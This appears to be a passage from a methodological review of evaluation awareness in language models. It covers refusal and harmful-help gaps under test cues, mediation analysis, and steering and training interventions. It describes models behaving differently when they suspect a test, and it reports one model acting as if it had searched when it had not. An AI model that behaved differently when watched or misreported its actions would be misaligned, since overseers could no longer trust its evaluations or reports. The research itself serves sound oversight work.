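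The effects don't cancel in this sample either, because the average gap in harmful help across the five models is −7.1 points. An analyst who reported only that average would miss that OLMo is an exception, but would be right that most of these models gave more harmful help under the evaluation framing.

Most of this contrast disappeared under the second judge, but there are reasons to doubt that judge. It sometimes labelled refusals unsafe because they named the harmful topic. It also labelled 45% of empty answers unsafe, until Burnat and Davidson overrode those labels. The disagreement between the judges leaves the contrast unconfirmed but doesn't show that it was an error.

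Training may also change the direction of the effect. The base version of OLMo, before instruction training, had a refusal rate 10.7 points lower under the evaluation framing than under the deployment framing. When the evaluation framing was compared with the neutral one, the change in its effect after training had p-values of 0.050 for refusal and 0.025 for harmful help. Resampling the 20 items raised these to 0.062 and 0.18. Burnat and Davidson attribute the second increase to unstable standard errors when harmful answers are rare. This is plausible, but testing more items would be a better way to resolve the difference than choosing one method over the other.

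### One notice, several sets of prompts

Jonnalagadda (2026) reports a clearer case of opposite shifts in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, an unreviewed draft by a single author. The notice in the system prompt told models that this was an evaluation and that the response would be reviewed by safety researchers and compared with deployment behaviour. The control prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant.

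The changes in refusal under the notice, in points with 95% intervals, depended heavily on the prompts:

| Prompts | Qwen3-235B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails safety prompts, all 125 | +4.0 (−4.8 to 14.5) | 0.0 (−10.4 to 12.8) |
| BeaverTails, selected subset (92 for Qwen3, 65 for Opus) | +21.7 (9.8 to 33.7) | −33.9 (−44.6 to −23.1) |
| Apollo collection, mixed set of 200 | +0.5 (−3.0 to 4.0) | 0.0 (−2.5 to 3.0) |
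| Apollo collection, 297 alignment tests | +5.4 (1.4 to 9.4) | −6.7 (−10.4 to −3.0) |

The large figures in the second row come only from prompts on which the model's reasoning did not clearly mention an evaluation, either with or without the notice. This selection depends on what the model did after reading the notice, so these prompts may not represent safety prompts in general.

But selection can't explain the whole discrepancy. Opus's subset contains 65 of the 75 safety prompts in that run, and the published figures imply that refusal also fell on the other ten. Refusal fell by about 35 points over all 75 prompts but did not change in the separate run on 125 prompts. Jonnalagadda attributes the null results largely to averaging over maths and knowledge questions, but the zero in the first row is for safety prompts alone. The two runs may have differed in some setting, such as whether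 the model reasoned before answering. Until someone finds the cause, neither figure for Opus on BeaverTails can be relied on.

The last row is the most credible because Jonnalagadda registered the analysis in advance and used every answer. The draft describes it as a fresh sample, but it used all the available prompts of this type, so it must include the 53 or so already in the mixed set. The two models differ by 12.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 if their errors are independent. Jonnalagadda tested six models in all, and a rough Gail-Simon test on them gives a statistic of 9.8, above the critical value of 7.5. On alignment tests, the same notice seems to make one model refuse more and another refuse less.

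The draft calls the other four models flat, which repeats the mistake Gelman and Stern described. DeepSeek's refusal rate rose by 5.0 points, almost the same as Qwen3's 5.4, but DeepSeek was tested on only 100 prompts and its interval includes zero. The data don't show that DeepSeek responds differently from Qwen3.

In the mixed set, all six models had an average change within 1.5 points of zero. This was partly cancellation for Qwen3, whose refusal rate rose by 5.7 points on the alignment tests and fell by 6.4 points on the capability tests. With about 50 prompts of each kind, that is three more refusals on the alignment tests and three fewer on the capability tests. Opus refused three fewer evaluation prompts and three more deployment prompts. This pattern fits masking, in which opposite changes cancel in the average, but counts this small could also arise by chance.

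A single cue can also contain several influences. The clause about comparison with deployment might encourage a model to answer normally, while the word "evaluation" might make it cautious. Jonnalagadda therefore tested the notice's three clauses separately on the alignment tests. For Opus, the separate effects added up to −7.7 points, compared with −6.7 for the full notice. For Qwen3, they added up to +5.1, compared with +5.4. None of the 18 individual effects across six models was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These results give no sign that the clauses' effects cancel, but they are too imprecise to show what each clause does.

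### Cues that push in one direction

The effects of a test cue do not always cancel. Garg and colleagues found that the explicit test cue increased refusal in all 24 combinations of model and language, significantly so in 23. Even a logging note that mentioned a safety team raised refusal in all 24, by 4.6 points on average, compared with a slightly different note that did not. The combinations share prompts and models, so they are not 24 independent confirmations, but effects with mixed signs would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

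The size of the effect still varied. The explicit cue raised refusal about 3.5 times as much for harmful requests as for harmless ones. Gemma-3-27B had little room to refuse more in Telugu and Kannada, where it already refused more than 91% of harmful requests without the cue. A smaller increase in such a category is partly a ceiling effect, and a test for variation in percentage-point changes will detect it as a difference between categories.

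Whether a cue raises or lowers compliance also depends on its wording. Of the 21 significant framing effects that Nayan and colleagues found, some raised compliance and others lowered it. An average over cues could therefore hide opposite effects even if each cue had the same effect in every model and category.

### The scaffold study

The same problem arises when testers change something other than a test cue. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models answering directly with the same models inside three scaffolds. It analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers it collected on four benchmarks. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, then answers each part in a separate call and combines the answers.

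On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them, the map-reduce scaffold raised the pooled rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras had planned a test of whether scaffolds affect models differently, and across all four benchmarks it strongly rejected equal effects (χ² = 493 on 15 degrees of freedom).

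Effects with opposite signs can come from a single mechanism. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, reports that under map-reduce Opus's rate fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, so both ended near 30%. Map-reduce usually drops the multiple-choice options from the partial questions, so it may weaken whatever tendency each model has when it sees the whole question. A test cue could likewise weaken a model's existing tendency in each category, so analysts should check the rates under each prompt before interpreting a reversal as the model being strategic in some categories and careless in others.

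An average effect that passes an equivalence test can also hide differences between models. The pooled effect of the multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, was −0.8 points, within the planned margin of ±2. For individual models, the effect ranged from −3.9 to +3.8. It was correct to call the scaffold equivalent on average, but a developer choosing a scaffold for GPT-5.2, one of the models at −3.9, would need the figure for that model.

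### Reporting many defensible analyses

When effects cancel, leaving out one category or model can change the average a lot, which gives analysts more freedom to influence the result. A *specification curve* shows how much the estimate depends on such choices. The analyst lists the defensible choices, runs every combination, and plots the estimates in order of size.

In the main curve, Gringras varied which benchmarks and models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. All 18 combinations showed a significant effect of map-reduce. A broader exploratory curve covered 384 combinations of nine choices. For the multi-agent scaffold, 74.2% of these showed a significant improvement in safety, although the main analysis found a small but significant decline. The sign of the effect depended on the analysis, which neither result shows alone.

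The 384 combinations reuse the same answers, so agreement among them is not independent evidence, and the percentage depends on which choices the analyst listed. A curve computed after data collection also can't vary the prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) varied the wording, using 36 pairs of evaluation and deployment framings around identical tasks, and measured how a signal in the models' activations changed with model size. The range of correlations across the 36 wordings included both values published in earlier work.

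For a table split by category, the useful choices to vary are the judge, the treatment of unclear verdicts, the cue and the category weights. Testers can then report how often each category's gap stays positive and how often the average gap does.

### Differences found after the fact

Looking for cancellation can produce false findings, because anyone who splits the data in enough ways will find subgroups that seem to disagree. If the testers in the invented evaluation had predicted that lying, hiding errors and leaking data would have larger gaps than the other five categories, they could have tested that prediction directly. The observed difference of 16 points, with a standard error of 5.1, would then have a p-value of about 0.002, compared with 0.13 from Cochran's Q. The planned contrast has more power to detect the predicted pattern because it tests only that pattern, whereas Q tests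 for any differences among the eight gaps.

The p-value of 0.002 isn't valid if the analyst chose the three largest gaps after seeing the table. If all eight true gaps were equal, the top three would exceed the other five by at least 16 points around 3% or 4% of the time. The chance would be higher if the analyst was also free to choose the top two or four. This is still some evidence for two groups, but much weaker evidence than a valid p-value of 0.002 would be.

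Predictions registered in advance are informative partly because they often fail. Gringras made four about how particular benchmarks would respond, and the data confirmed one. Gringras predicted no change on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, but accuracy fell by 19.3 points under map-reduce. Someone who saw that result first could have come up with an explanation and presented it as a prediction.

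Detecting a difference between categories also takes far more data than detecting an average gap. If a quarter of the items change verdict, as in the invented evaluation, testers need about 540 items for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 6 points. To compare one half of the items with the other, they subtract two estimates that each rest on half the data, which doubles the standard error. Detecting a 6-point difference between the halves therefore takes four times as many items, or about 2,150. A 3-point difference takes 16 times the original 540, or about 8,600. Comparing one category with the other seven takes about nine times as many items as detecting an average gap of the same size.

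Differences between models take fewer items to detect, because every model can answer every item. If errors in two models are independent, detecting a difference between their gaps takes about twice as many items as detecting a single gap of the same size. Burnat and Davidson's pilot suggests that they would need 439 items to detect OLMo's gap in harmful help and 884 to detect its change in refusal. Their planned study has 480. These forecasts assume that the effects observed on 20 items are the true ones, so the study could need many more.

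The best follow-up for the invented evaluation would be to register the contrast between the three categories and the other five, then write new items for all eight. About 40 new items per category would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 points. Since the testers found the contrast by looking at the table, they should plan for a smaller difference. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points would take about 160 items per category.

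## What it takes to show that awareness explains the gap

The third dispute is about the cause of the gap. In the main invented evaluation, the model may have behaved better under the test cue because it recognised a test, because the cue reminded it of safety, or simply because the wording changed. Analysts try to separate these explanations by dropping the runs that mention testing, adding measured awareness to the regression, or changing awareness itself and seeing whether behaviour changes too.

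All three are attempts to measure *mediation*, the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable, here awareness. Write U(p, A_q) for the unsafe rate under prompt p if the model's awareness were what it is under prompt q, with d for the deployment-like prompt and t for the one with a test cue. The gap then splits in two:

gap = [ U(d, A_d) − U(d, A_t) ] + [ U(d, A_t) − U(t, A_t) ]

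The first bracket is the mediated part, and the second is the rest of the cue's effect. U(d, A_t) is the unsafe rate under the deployment-like prompt with the awareness that the test cue produces. Nobody can observe this rate, so every method of estimating it relies on assumptions.

### Dropping the runs that mention testing

Dropping the runs in which the model mentions testing assumes that the remaining runs differ from them only in awareness. This is often false, because the model mentions testing only after reading the prompt, and whatever made it suspect a test may also have made it more careful.

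Suppose testers collect 1,000 runs with a test cue in the prompt and 1,000 without it, and in half of each set something about the request makes the model wary. Wary runs are unsafe 10% of the time with or without the cue. When the cue is present, 60% of the wary runs also mention testing, but this doesn't affect whether they are unsafe. In the other runs, the cue acts as a safety reminder and lowers the unsafe rate from 50% to 38%.

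| | Unsafe, deployment-like prompt | Unsafe, test cue, all runs | Unsafe, test cue, no mention of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary runs | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 20 of 200 |
| Other runs | 250 of 500 | 190 of 500 | 190 of 500 |
| All | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |

Awareness causes none of the 6-point gap. But the gap disappears when the analyst drops the 300 runs that mention testing, because all of those runs were wary. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that awareness explains the whole gap.

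The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model that stops mentioning tests can still recognise them and act on that. When Montoya and colleagues repeated their resampling experiment on a smaller coding model, a difference of 65.3 points in type hints remained. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* studied similar models and found that they voiced nearly all of their awareness by default, but left a significant amount unvoiced when they had to answer without reasoning first. How much awareness this method removes therefore depends on the model and its instructions.

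Some testing software drops runs during testing. In Petri, which the UK AI Security Institute built on, one language model plays the user and the environment for the model under test. The first model can roll a conversation back and try another approach, and it often does so when the tested model refuses or suspects a test. This tends to select final branches without refusals or suspicion. Souly and colleagues therefore report each outcome for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over branches.

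### Adding awareness to the regression

Adding measured awareness to the regression keeps all 2,000 runs in this example but gives the same wrong answer, that awareness explains the whole gap. Runs that don't mention testing are unsafe 30% of the time under either prompt, so the coefficient for the prompt is zero. Runs that do mention testing are unsafe 20 percentage points less often. The cue raises the share of runs that mention testing by 30 points, so the estimated mediated effect is 0.30 × 20 = 6 points, which equals the gap.

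The regression is valid only if nothing unmeasured influences both awareness and behaviour, and the cue doesn't change anything else that influences both. Assigning the prompts at random guarantees neither condition, because it doesn't assign awareness at random. The words "safety evaluation" might well make a model more cautious, and that caution might lead it both to mention testing and to refuse.

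Poor measurement of awareness usually biases the estimate the other way. Suppose the cue makes the model aware in 60% of runs and awareness lowers the unsafe rate by 10 points, which accounts for the whole 6-point gap. If the indicator detects a random half of the aware runs, the rest are counted as unaware and make unaware runs look safer than they are. The regression then attributes only 1.7 of the 6 points to awareness.

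A yes-or-no indicator also combines different kinds of awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in runs where it thought the user was testing its capabilities than in runs where it thought the user was testing its boundaries. A single coefficient for awareness would average the two, and its size would depend on how often each kind occurs in a category.

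### Comparing runs of the same item

A comparison of aware and unaware runs can mostly reflect differences between items, as in the reversed comparison of chat and agentic runs. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* notes that the prompts that lead a model to mention testing are often ones it tends to refuse anyway.

That study therefore compared runs of the same question. It used Fortress, a benchmark of national-security and public-safety risks, and kept only questions on which some runs mentioned testing and others didn't. The difference in refusal between these two groups of runs varied a good deal during training. It seemed to grow during the final reinforcement-learning stage, but the estimates were too noisy to show a steady trend.

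A within-item comparison controls for anything fixed about an item, such as its topic or stakes, but not for wariness that varies between runs of the same item.

It may also answer a narrower question than the analyst wants. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri measured suspicion without waiting for the model to voice it. At each sentence break in the reasoning, he calculated the probability that the model would next write "The user might be testing", and he took the highest value as the run's score. For Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, voiced awareness in any of a prompt's 100 runs explained 24.9% of the variance in the score, and voiced awareness in the particular run explained 0.4%.

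If that probability is a fair measure of suspicion, the model is about equally suspicious in every run of the same item, and the runs differ mostly in whether it happens to write its suspicion down. A within-item comparison then estimates the effect of writing it down, and could show no difference even if suspicion made every run of the item safer. Aranguri points out that writing it down may still matter, since the model's answer depends on the text before it.

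### Why a shrinking coefficient is not a share explained

Many analysts fit the regression first without awareness and then with it, and report the fall in the prompt's coefficient as the share that awareness explains. This works in a linear regression if the assumptions above hold and awareness has the same effect under both prompts. It fails in log-odds because adding any strong predictor of the outcome tends to make the other coefficients larger (non-collapsibility), which can hide the fall.

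In the next example, awareness and behaviour share no hidden causes, so we can validly split the gap into a part mediated by awareness and a remainder.

| | Unsafe, unaware runs | Unsafe, aware runs | Share of runs aware | Unsafe, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment-like prompt | 90% | 10% | 40% | 58% |
| Test cue | 81.8% | 5.3% | 50% | 43.5% |

If awareness under the deployment-like prompt rose from 40% to 50% of runs, the unsafe rate there would fall from 58% to 50%. The mediated part is therefore 8 points, more than half of the 14.5-point gap. But the prompt's coefficient rises from 0.58 to 0.69 when awareness is added to the regression, so by the usual calculation awareness would explain −19% of the effect.

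Analysts can avoid this by predicting unsafe rates from the fitted model, as in the calculation of the 8 points, and reporting the mediated part in percentage points.

### The missing covariance

Averaging over categories can mislead even when the gap is measured in percentage points. Suppose an evaluation has two categories of equal size and an overall gap of 6 points.

| | Rise in awareness from the cue (points) | Fall in unsafe rate from awareness (points) | Mediated effect (points) |
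|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 80 | 15 | 12 |
| Category B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 10 | 6 |

The mediated effect averages 6 points, so awareness explains the whole gap. An analyst who instead multiplies the two averages gets 0.40 × 10 = 4 points and wrongly reports that awareness explains only two thirds of the gap.

If the 15 and the 5 are swapped, category A has a mediated effect of 4 points and category B still has none, so the true average is 2 points. The product of the averages is still 4. The same summary figures are therefore consistent with a true effect of either 6 points or 2.

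Kenny, Korchmaros and Bolger (2003), in *Lower Level Mediation in Multilevel Models*, identified the missing term:

average mediated effect = ā × b̄ + cov(a_c, b_c)

Here a_c is the rise in awareness in category c, b_c is the fall in the unsafe rate that awareness causes there, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The covariance is +2 in the first version of the example and −2 in the second. It is positive when the cue tends to raise awareness more in the categories where awareness lowers the unsafe rate more.

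A mixed-effects model can estimate the covariance between the two effects if the analyst gives both effects random slopes and fits the two equations together. Fitting the equations separately leaves the covariance out. With eight categories the estimate would be very rough, since even a correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant. It is simpler to multiply the two effects within each category and then average the products, though the product for a category with only 50 items will be noisy.

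Real effects can vary enough between categories that multiplying their averages gives a different result from multiplying within each category and then averaging. Jonnalagadda's evaluation notice raised the rate at which Qwen3-235B mentioned evaluation by 3 points on maths questions, 24 on general knowledge, 54 on safety and 70 on truthfulness. In Jonnalagadda's first analysis, the estimated effects of voiced awareness on refusal in those categories were 0, 0, +22 and +2 points. The first method gives a mediated effect of 2.3 points and the second gives 3.4. Both figures depend mostly on the +22 estimate for safety questions.

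### A mediation estimate that did not replicate

To get the +22, Jonnalagadda compared the refusal rate on each safety prompt with and without the notice. On 63 prompts, the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation only when the notice was present, and on 62 others it never mentioned evaluation. With the notice, refusal rose by 22.2 points more in the first group than in the second (95% interval 1.4 to 42.9), as one would expect if voicing awareness caused refusals.

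Jonnagaladda then preregistered a replication and ran it on 200 new safety prompts. The estimate fell to −1.7 points, with an interval from −17.5 to 13.9. The notice raised refusal by about 20 points on the 100 prompts where it led the model to mention evaluation, and by about 22 points on the 92 where the model never mentioned it.

The original result had been fragile. After checking the judge against human labels, Jonnalagadda had changed which kinds of statement counted as awareness. Under the earlier definition, the same data had shown no mediation. The change was reasonable, but it gave the result an extra chance to reach significance.

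The replication is good evidence against a large effect of voiced awareness in this setting, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The two estimates differ by 24 points with a standard error of about 13, so they are not clearly inconsistent. Their precision-weighted average is about +7 points, with an interval from −6 to +20. That average is probably too high, because the first result was singled out for being striking.

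The method also can't separate cause from correlation. The two groups of prompts differ in how the model reacted to the notice, and Jonnalagadda concedes that a hidden decision to refuse could produce both the refusal and the mention of evaluation. The label also misses cases. In the human-checked sample, the final definition covers 61 of the 105 runs that people called aware, so some prompts in the "never mentioned it" group probably belong in the other one, which would pull the estimate towards zero.

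### Changing awareness directly

Changing awareness experimentally removes the problem of shared causes. The testers in the main invented evaluation could run all 400 items under both prompts, with and without an intervention that suppresses awareness. If awareness explained the whole gap, suppressing it would reduce the gap from 6 points to zero. The testers wouldn't need to multiply averages, so the covariance wouldn't matter either.

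But 400 items are too few for this. The difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 3.5 points if their errors are independent, so the testers would detect a fall from 6 points to zero only about 40% of the time. They would need about 1,100 items for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The method also assumes that the intervention changes only the model's awareness. How well this assumption holds depends on whether the experimenter edits the model's reasoning, activations or training.

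### The dispute over voiced awareness

In 2026 two groups edited the reasoning text and came to different conclusions. Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom, in a joint study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, argued that voiced awareness inflates measured safety. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, 3% to 6% of runs in their study voiced awareness, and the refusal rate for harmful requests was 3 to 18 percentage points higher in those runs. That is only a correlation, but Aranguri says their experiments also showed that sentences about evaluation in the reasoning cause Kimi K2.5 to refuse more on the Fortress benchmark.

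By these figures, the effect on a model's overall score would be small. Even if voicing awareness made 6% of runs refuse 18 points more often, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 1.1 points. At the bottom of both ranges, it would rise by 0.1 points. The effect could still be large for a model or category where voiced awareness is common.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, whose study Jonnalagadda describes as a large-scale causal test. They used eight open-weight reasoning models and four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In one experiment they inserted a sentence about being evaluated a third of the way through the model's reasoning, then let the model continue. In the control runs they inserted a sentence of self-reflection unrelated to evaluation, to account for the effect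 of inserting any text. In another experiment they cut the reasoning before the first mention of evaluation and resampled until the model finished without mentioning it.

They measured changes in the distribution of answers with Cohen's ω, where 0.1 is conventionally a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Inserting awareness had effects of at most 0.06 in the pooled results, and removing it had effects of at most 0.12. When they compared runs of the same prompt with and without voiced awareness, leaving the reasoning unedited, answers differed by at most 3.7 points. They concluded that noticing a test often doesn't lead a model to change its answer.

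They also say that shifts in opposite directions cancel out in their pooled results. On the political benchmark, GPT-OSS-120b shifted 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that shifted became noncommittal. On the safety benchmark, Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect and the other models hardly shifted. Even so, most models showed small shifts on most benchmarks.

The timing of the inserted sentence matters for interpreting the null result. The sentence moved political answers 11.3 points towards noncommittal ones when inserted at the very start of the reasoning, but had almost no effect when inserted a third of the way through. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff infer that models settle on an answer early and express awareness afterwards. The result could also mean that awareness influences the answer only if it comes early enough, in which case most of their insertions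 came too late to test for that influence.

Their experiments had two further limitations. Few answers on their safety and alignment benchmarks were unsafe, so awareness had little room to make the models safer. When the researchers tried to remove awareness, models often brought it up again, and many attempts reached the limit of 20 resamples. Even where the words were deleted, the models may still have suspected a test.

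The two groups' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both are compatible with a real effect in some models on some prompts and a small effect on most overall scores. Kimi K2.5 was in both studies, and its score hardly changed on the safety benchmark that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff used, so the prompts or the method of editing probably account for some of the difference. Running both methods on the same model and the same Fortress prompts would help to explain it.

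Results for refusal may not carry over to other behaviour. As Jonnalagadda notes, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that awareness in the reasoning did affect how often models took covert actions in tests for scheming.

### Knowledge of how tests work

Editing text can't change awareness that a model never expresses in text. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) instead changed the models' knowledge by training three models on about 106 million tokens of invented documents. These described typical features of evaluations, such as ethical dilemmas, placeholder text and unusually broad access, but contained no actual test items.

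This training raised Nemotron's refusal rate from 9.7% to 30.7% on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for AI agents. On another test, it cut the model's rate of harmful actions from 39.7% to 2.8%. The researchers then removed all responses that voiced awareness. Nemotron still refused more often on five of six benchmarks, by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and Qwen3 did so on four, by an average of 9.1.

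Removing those responses is the same flawed procedure as before, but here the likely bias makes the finding more credible. If the training made models voice awareness more often, and those responses were unusually safe, removing them would make the trained models look less safe, yet the effect remained after they were removed.

It is less clear whether recognising tests caused the effect. Training on documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas might make a model more cautious everywhere, and Nemotron's refusals of harmless requests on one benchmark rose from 4.5% to 12.2%. The Triggers benchmark has hypothetical and real versions. If the training worked by helping models to spot tests, we might expect a larger effect on the hypothetical version. Nemotron's refusals fit that pattern, rising 8.5 points on the hypothetical version and 0.5 on the real one. But Qwen3's refusals rose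 by 15 points on both, and GLM 4.7 Flash's rose only on the real one.

GLM is an exception in other ways too. It refused less on AgentHarm after the training. Its rate of harmful actions fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but training on random web pages lowered it slightly further, to 8.0%. A comparison on ordinary user requests would help show whether the training taught the models to recognise tests or made them more cautious in general.

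### Steering that may act on refusal directly

Other researchers steer the model's activations along or away from an internal direction associated with awareness. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open-weight models, and according to Jonnalagadda the resulting shifts in compliance differed in sign and size between models. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a similar test from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering against an internal feature for fake or suspicious content made the model voice much less awareness and misbehave more. The speaker interprets this as the expected result if the feature causally affects behaviour.

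Such a direction may also affect refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell while a model was writing about being evaluated, then held each one at its average level from the rest of the reasoning. Before the intervention, models voiced awareness in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons this way cut that to at most 1.4%.

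Refusal fell too, and the drop in mentions of tests doesn't fully explain it. On questions where QwQ-32B voiced no awareness with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding random neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5%.

To see how much of the fall came from a direct push on refusal, the team repeated the intervention but left the model's activity along a known refusal direction unchanged. This restored about half of the lost refusals. They divided the total fall as follows:

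| Route from the neurons to refusal | Share of the fall in refusal |
|---|---|
| Direct push along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Unvoiced awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |
| Loss of the text about testing | 4–10% |

The last two rows are upper limits on what awareness explains. Together they come to about half, so attributing the whole fall to reduced awareness would overstate its effect at least twofold. The direct share could be even larger, because the refusal directions may miss some of what drives refusal, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. With a single direction from one layer, though, they estimated the direct share at 35% and 55%. The analysis covers only one model, but it is a good reason not to treat steering as an intervention on awareness alone.

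### When recognition and setting cannot be separated

Any method of separating awareness from the rest of the test setting needs some test runs that the model did not recognise as tests, and there may be hardly any. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified complete transcripts as tests or real use. It marked 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious features of the transcripts' format, such as exam-style questions.

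At 98.9%, an evaluation with 1,000 runs has 11 that pass for real use. If about 30% of such runs were unsafe, an estimate of that rate from 11 runs would have a standard error of 14 percentage points. At 100%, there are no such runs, and a regression could produce an estimate only by extrapolating.

The detector measures whether a model can recognise tests when asked, which is not the same as suspecting one while working. In the alignment tests from the same study, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs. An analyst who relied on those mentions would label most test runs "unaware", but the model might have suspected a test in many of them without mentioning it.

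The OpenAI team avoided the problem by making the test resemble real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, kept the text up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. By all three measures, awareness in these simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real conversations. If awareness is equally common in the test and in use, there is much less reason to correct for it. The simulation's forecasts of behaviour in real use were informative but sometimes badly wrong. For example, it predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the actual figure was 35.2.

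Real conversations also rarely contain the situations that worry safety testers most. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

### Awareness from the task and from the environment

For those rare situations, it helps to know what gives the test away. Souly and colleagues distinguish *task-driven* awareness, which comes from what the model has to do, from *environment-driven* awareness, which comes from flaws in the simulation such as implausible users or fake-looking tool outputs. They separated the two with three sets of transcripts:

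- real coding sessions from the institute's own staff,
- the same kinds of coding task in the simulated environment,
- sabotage scenarios in the simulated environment.

The real and simulated coding sessions differ only in environment, so a model that can tell them apart has found a flaw in the simulation. The sabotage scenarios differ from the simulated sessions in task. Most models could pick out only the sabotage scenarios, so they recognised the tests mainly from the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario.

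Better simulation can reduce environment-driven awareness. Souly and colleagues explain that task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes tasks that testers care about, and a well-informed model has good reason to doubt such a request. They add that the model's behaviour in the test would still be representative if it would be just as suspicious of the same tasks in real use.

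If that argument holds, an analyst should want to remove only the suspicion caused by flaws in the simulation, because the gap it creates makes the test misleading. Suspicion caused by the task itself would arise in real use as well as in the test, so suppressing it would mean measuring a less suspicious model than the one people will use. The argument fails if real use gives the model extra evidence that the stakes are genuine, such as a long history with the same user.

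### A model trained to reveal its awareness

All of these methods depend on measuring awareness, and the usual measure, how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being evaluated, may be getting less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so anyone tracking only those would have concluded that awareness had declined.

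To check other measures, researchers need to know in which runs a model recognised a test. The paper trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and then trained it not to discuss evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. The sign labels each run. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, telling the model in its instructions that this was an evaluation raised the share of runs with the sign from 5.0% to 94.3%.

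The team then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using the model's activations. They tested ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably beat chance. An analyst who adds a probe score to the regression as "awareness" may therefore be adding mostly noise, which would understate how much of the gap awareness explains.

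Without a hint in the instructions, the model mostly produces the sign on exam-like questions. The sign appeared in 99.7% of runs on MMLU but in only 0.2% on a set of agentic misalignment scenarios. The rate was still only 0.4% when the instructions called those scenarios an evaluation. The label is therefore least informative for dramatic scenarios like these, in which other models often suspect a test. The model also produces the sign in the same run as its answer, so the same causes can affect both the sign and the behaviour, as they can with a spoken suspicion.
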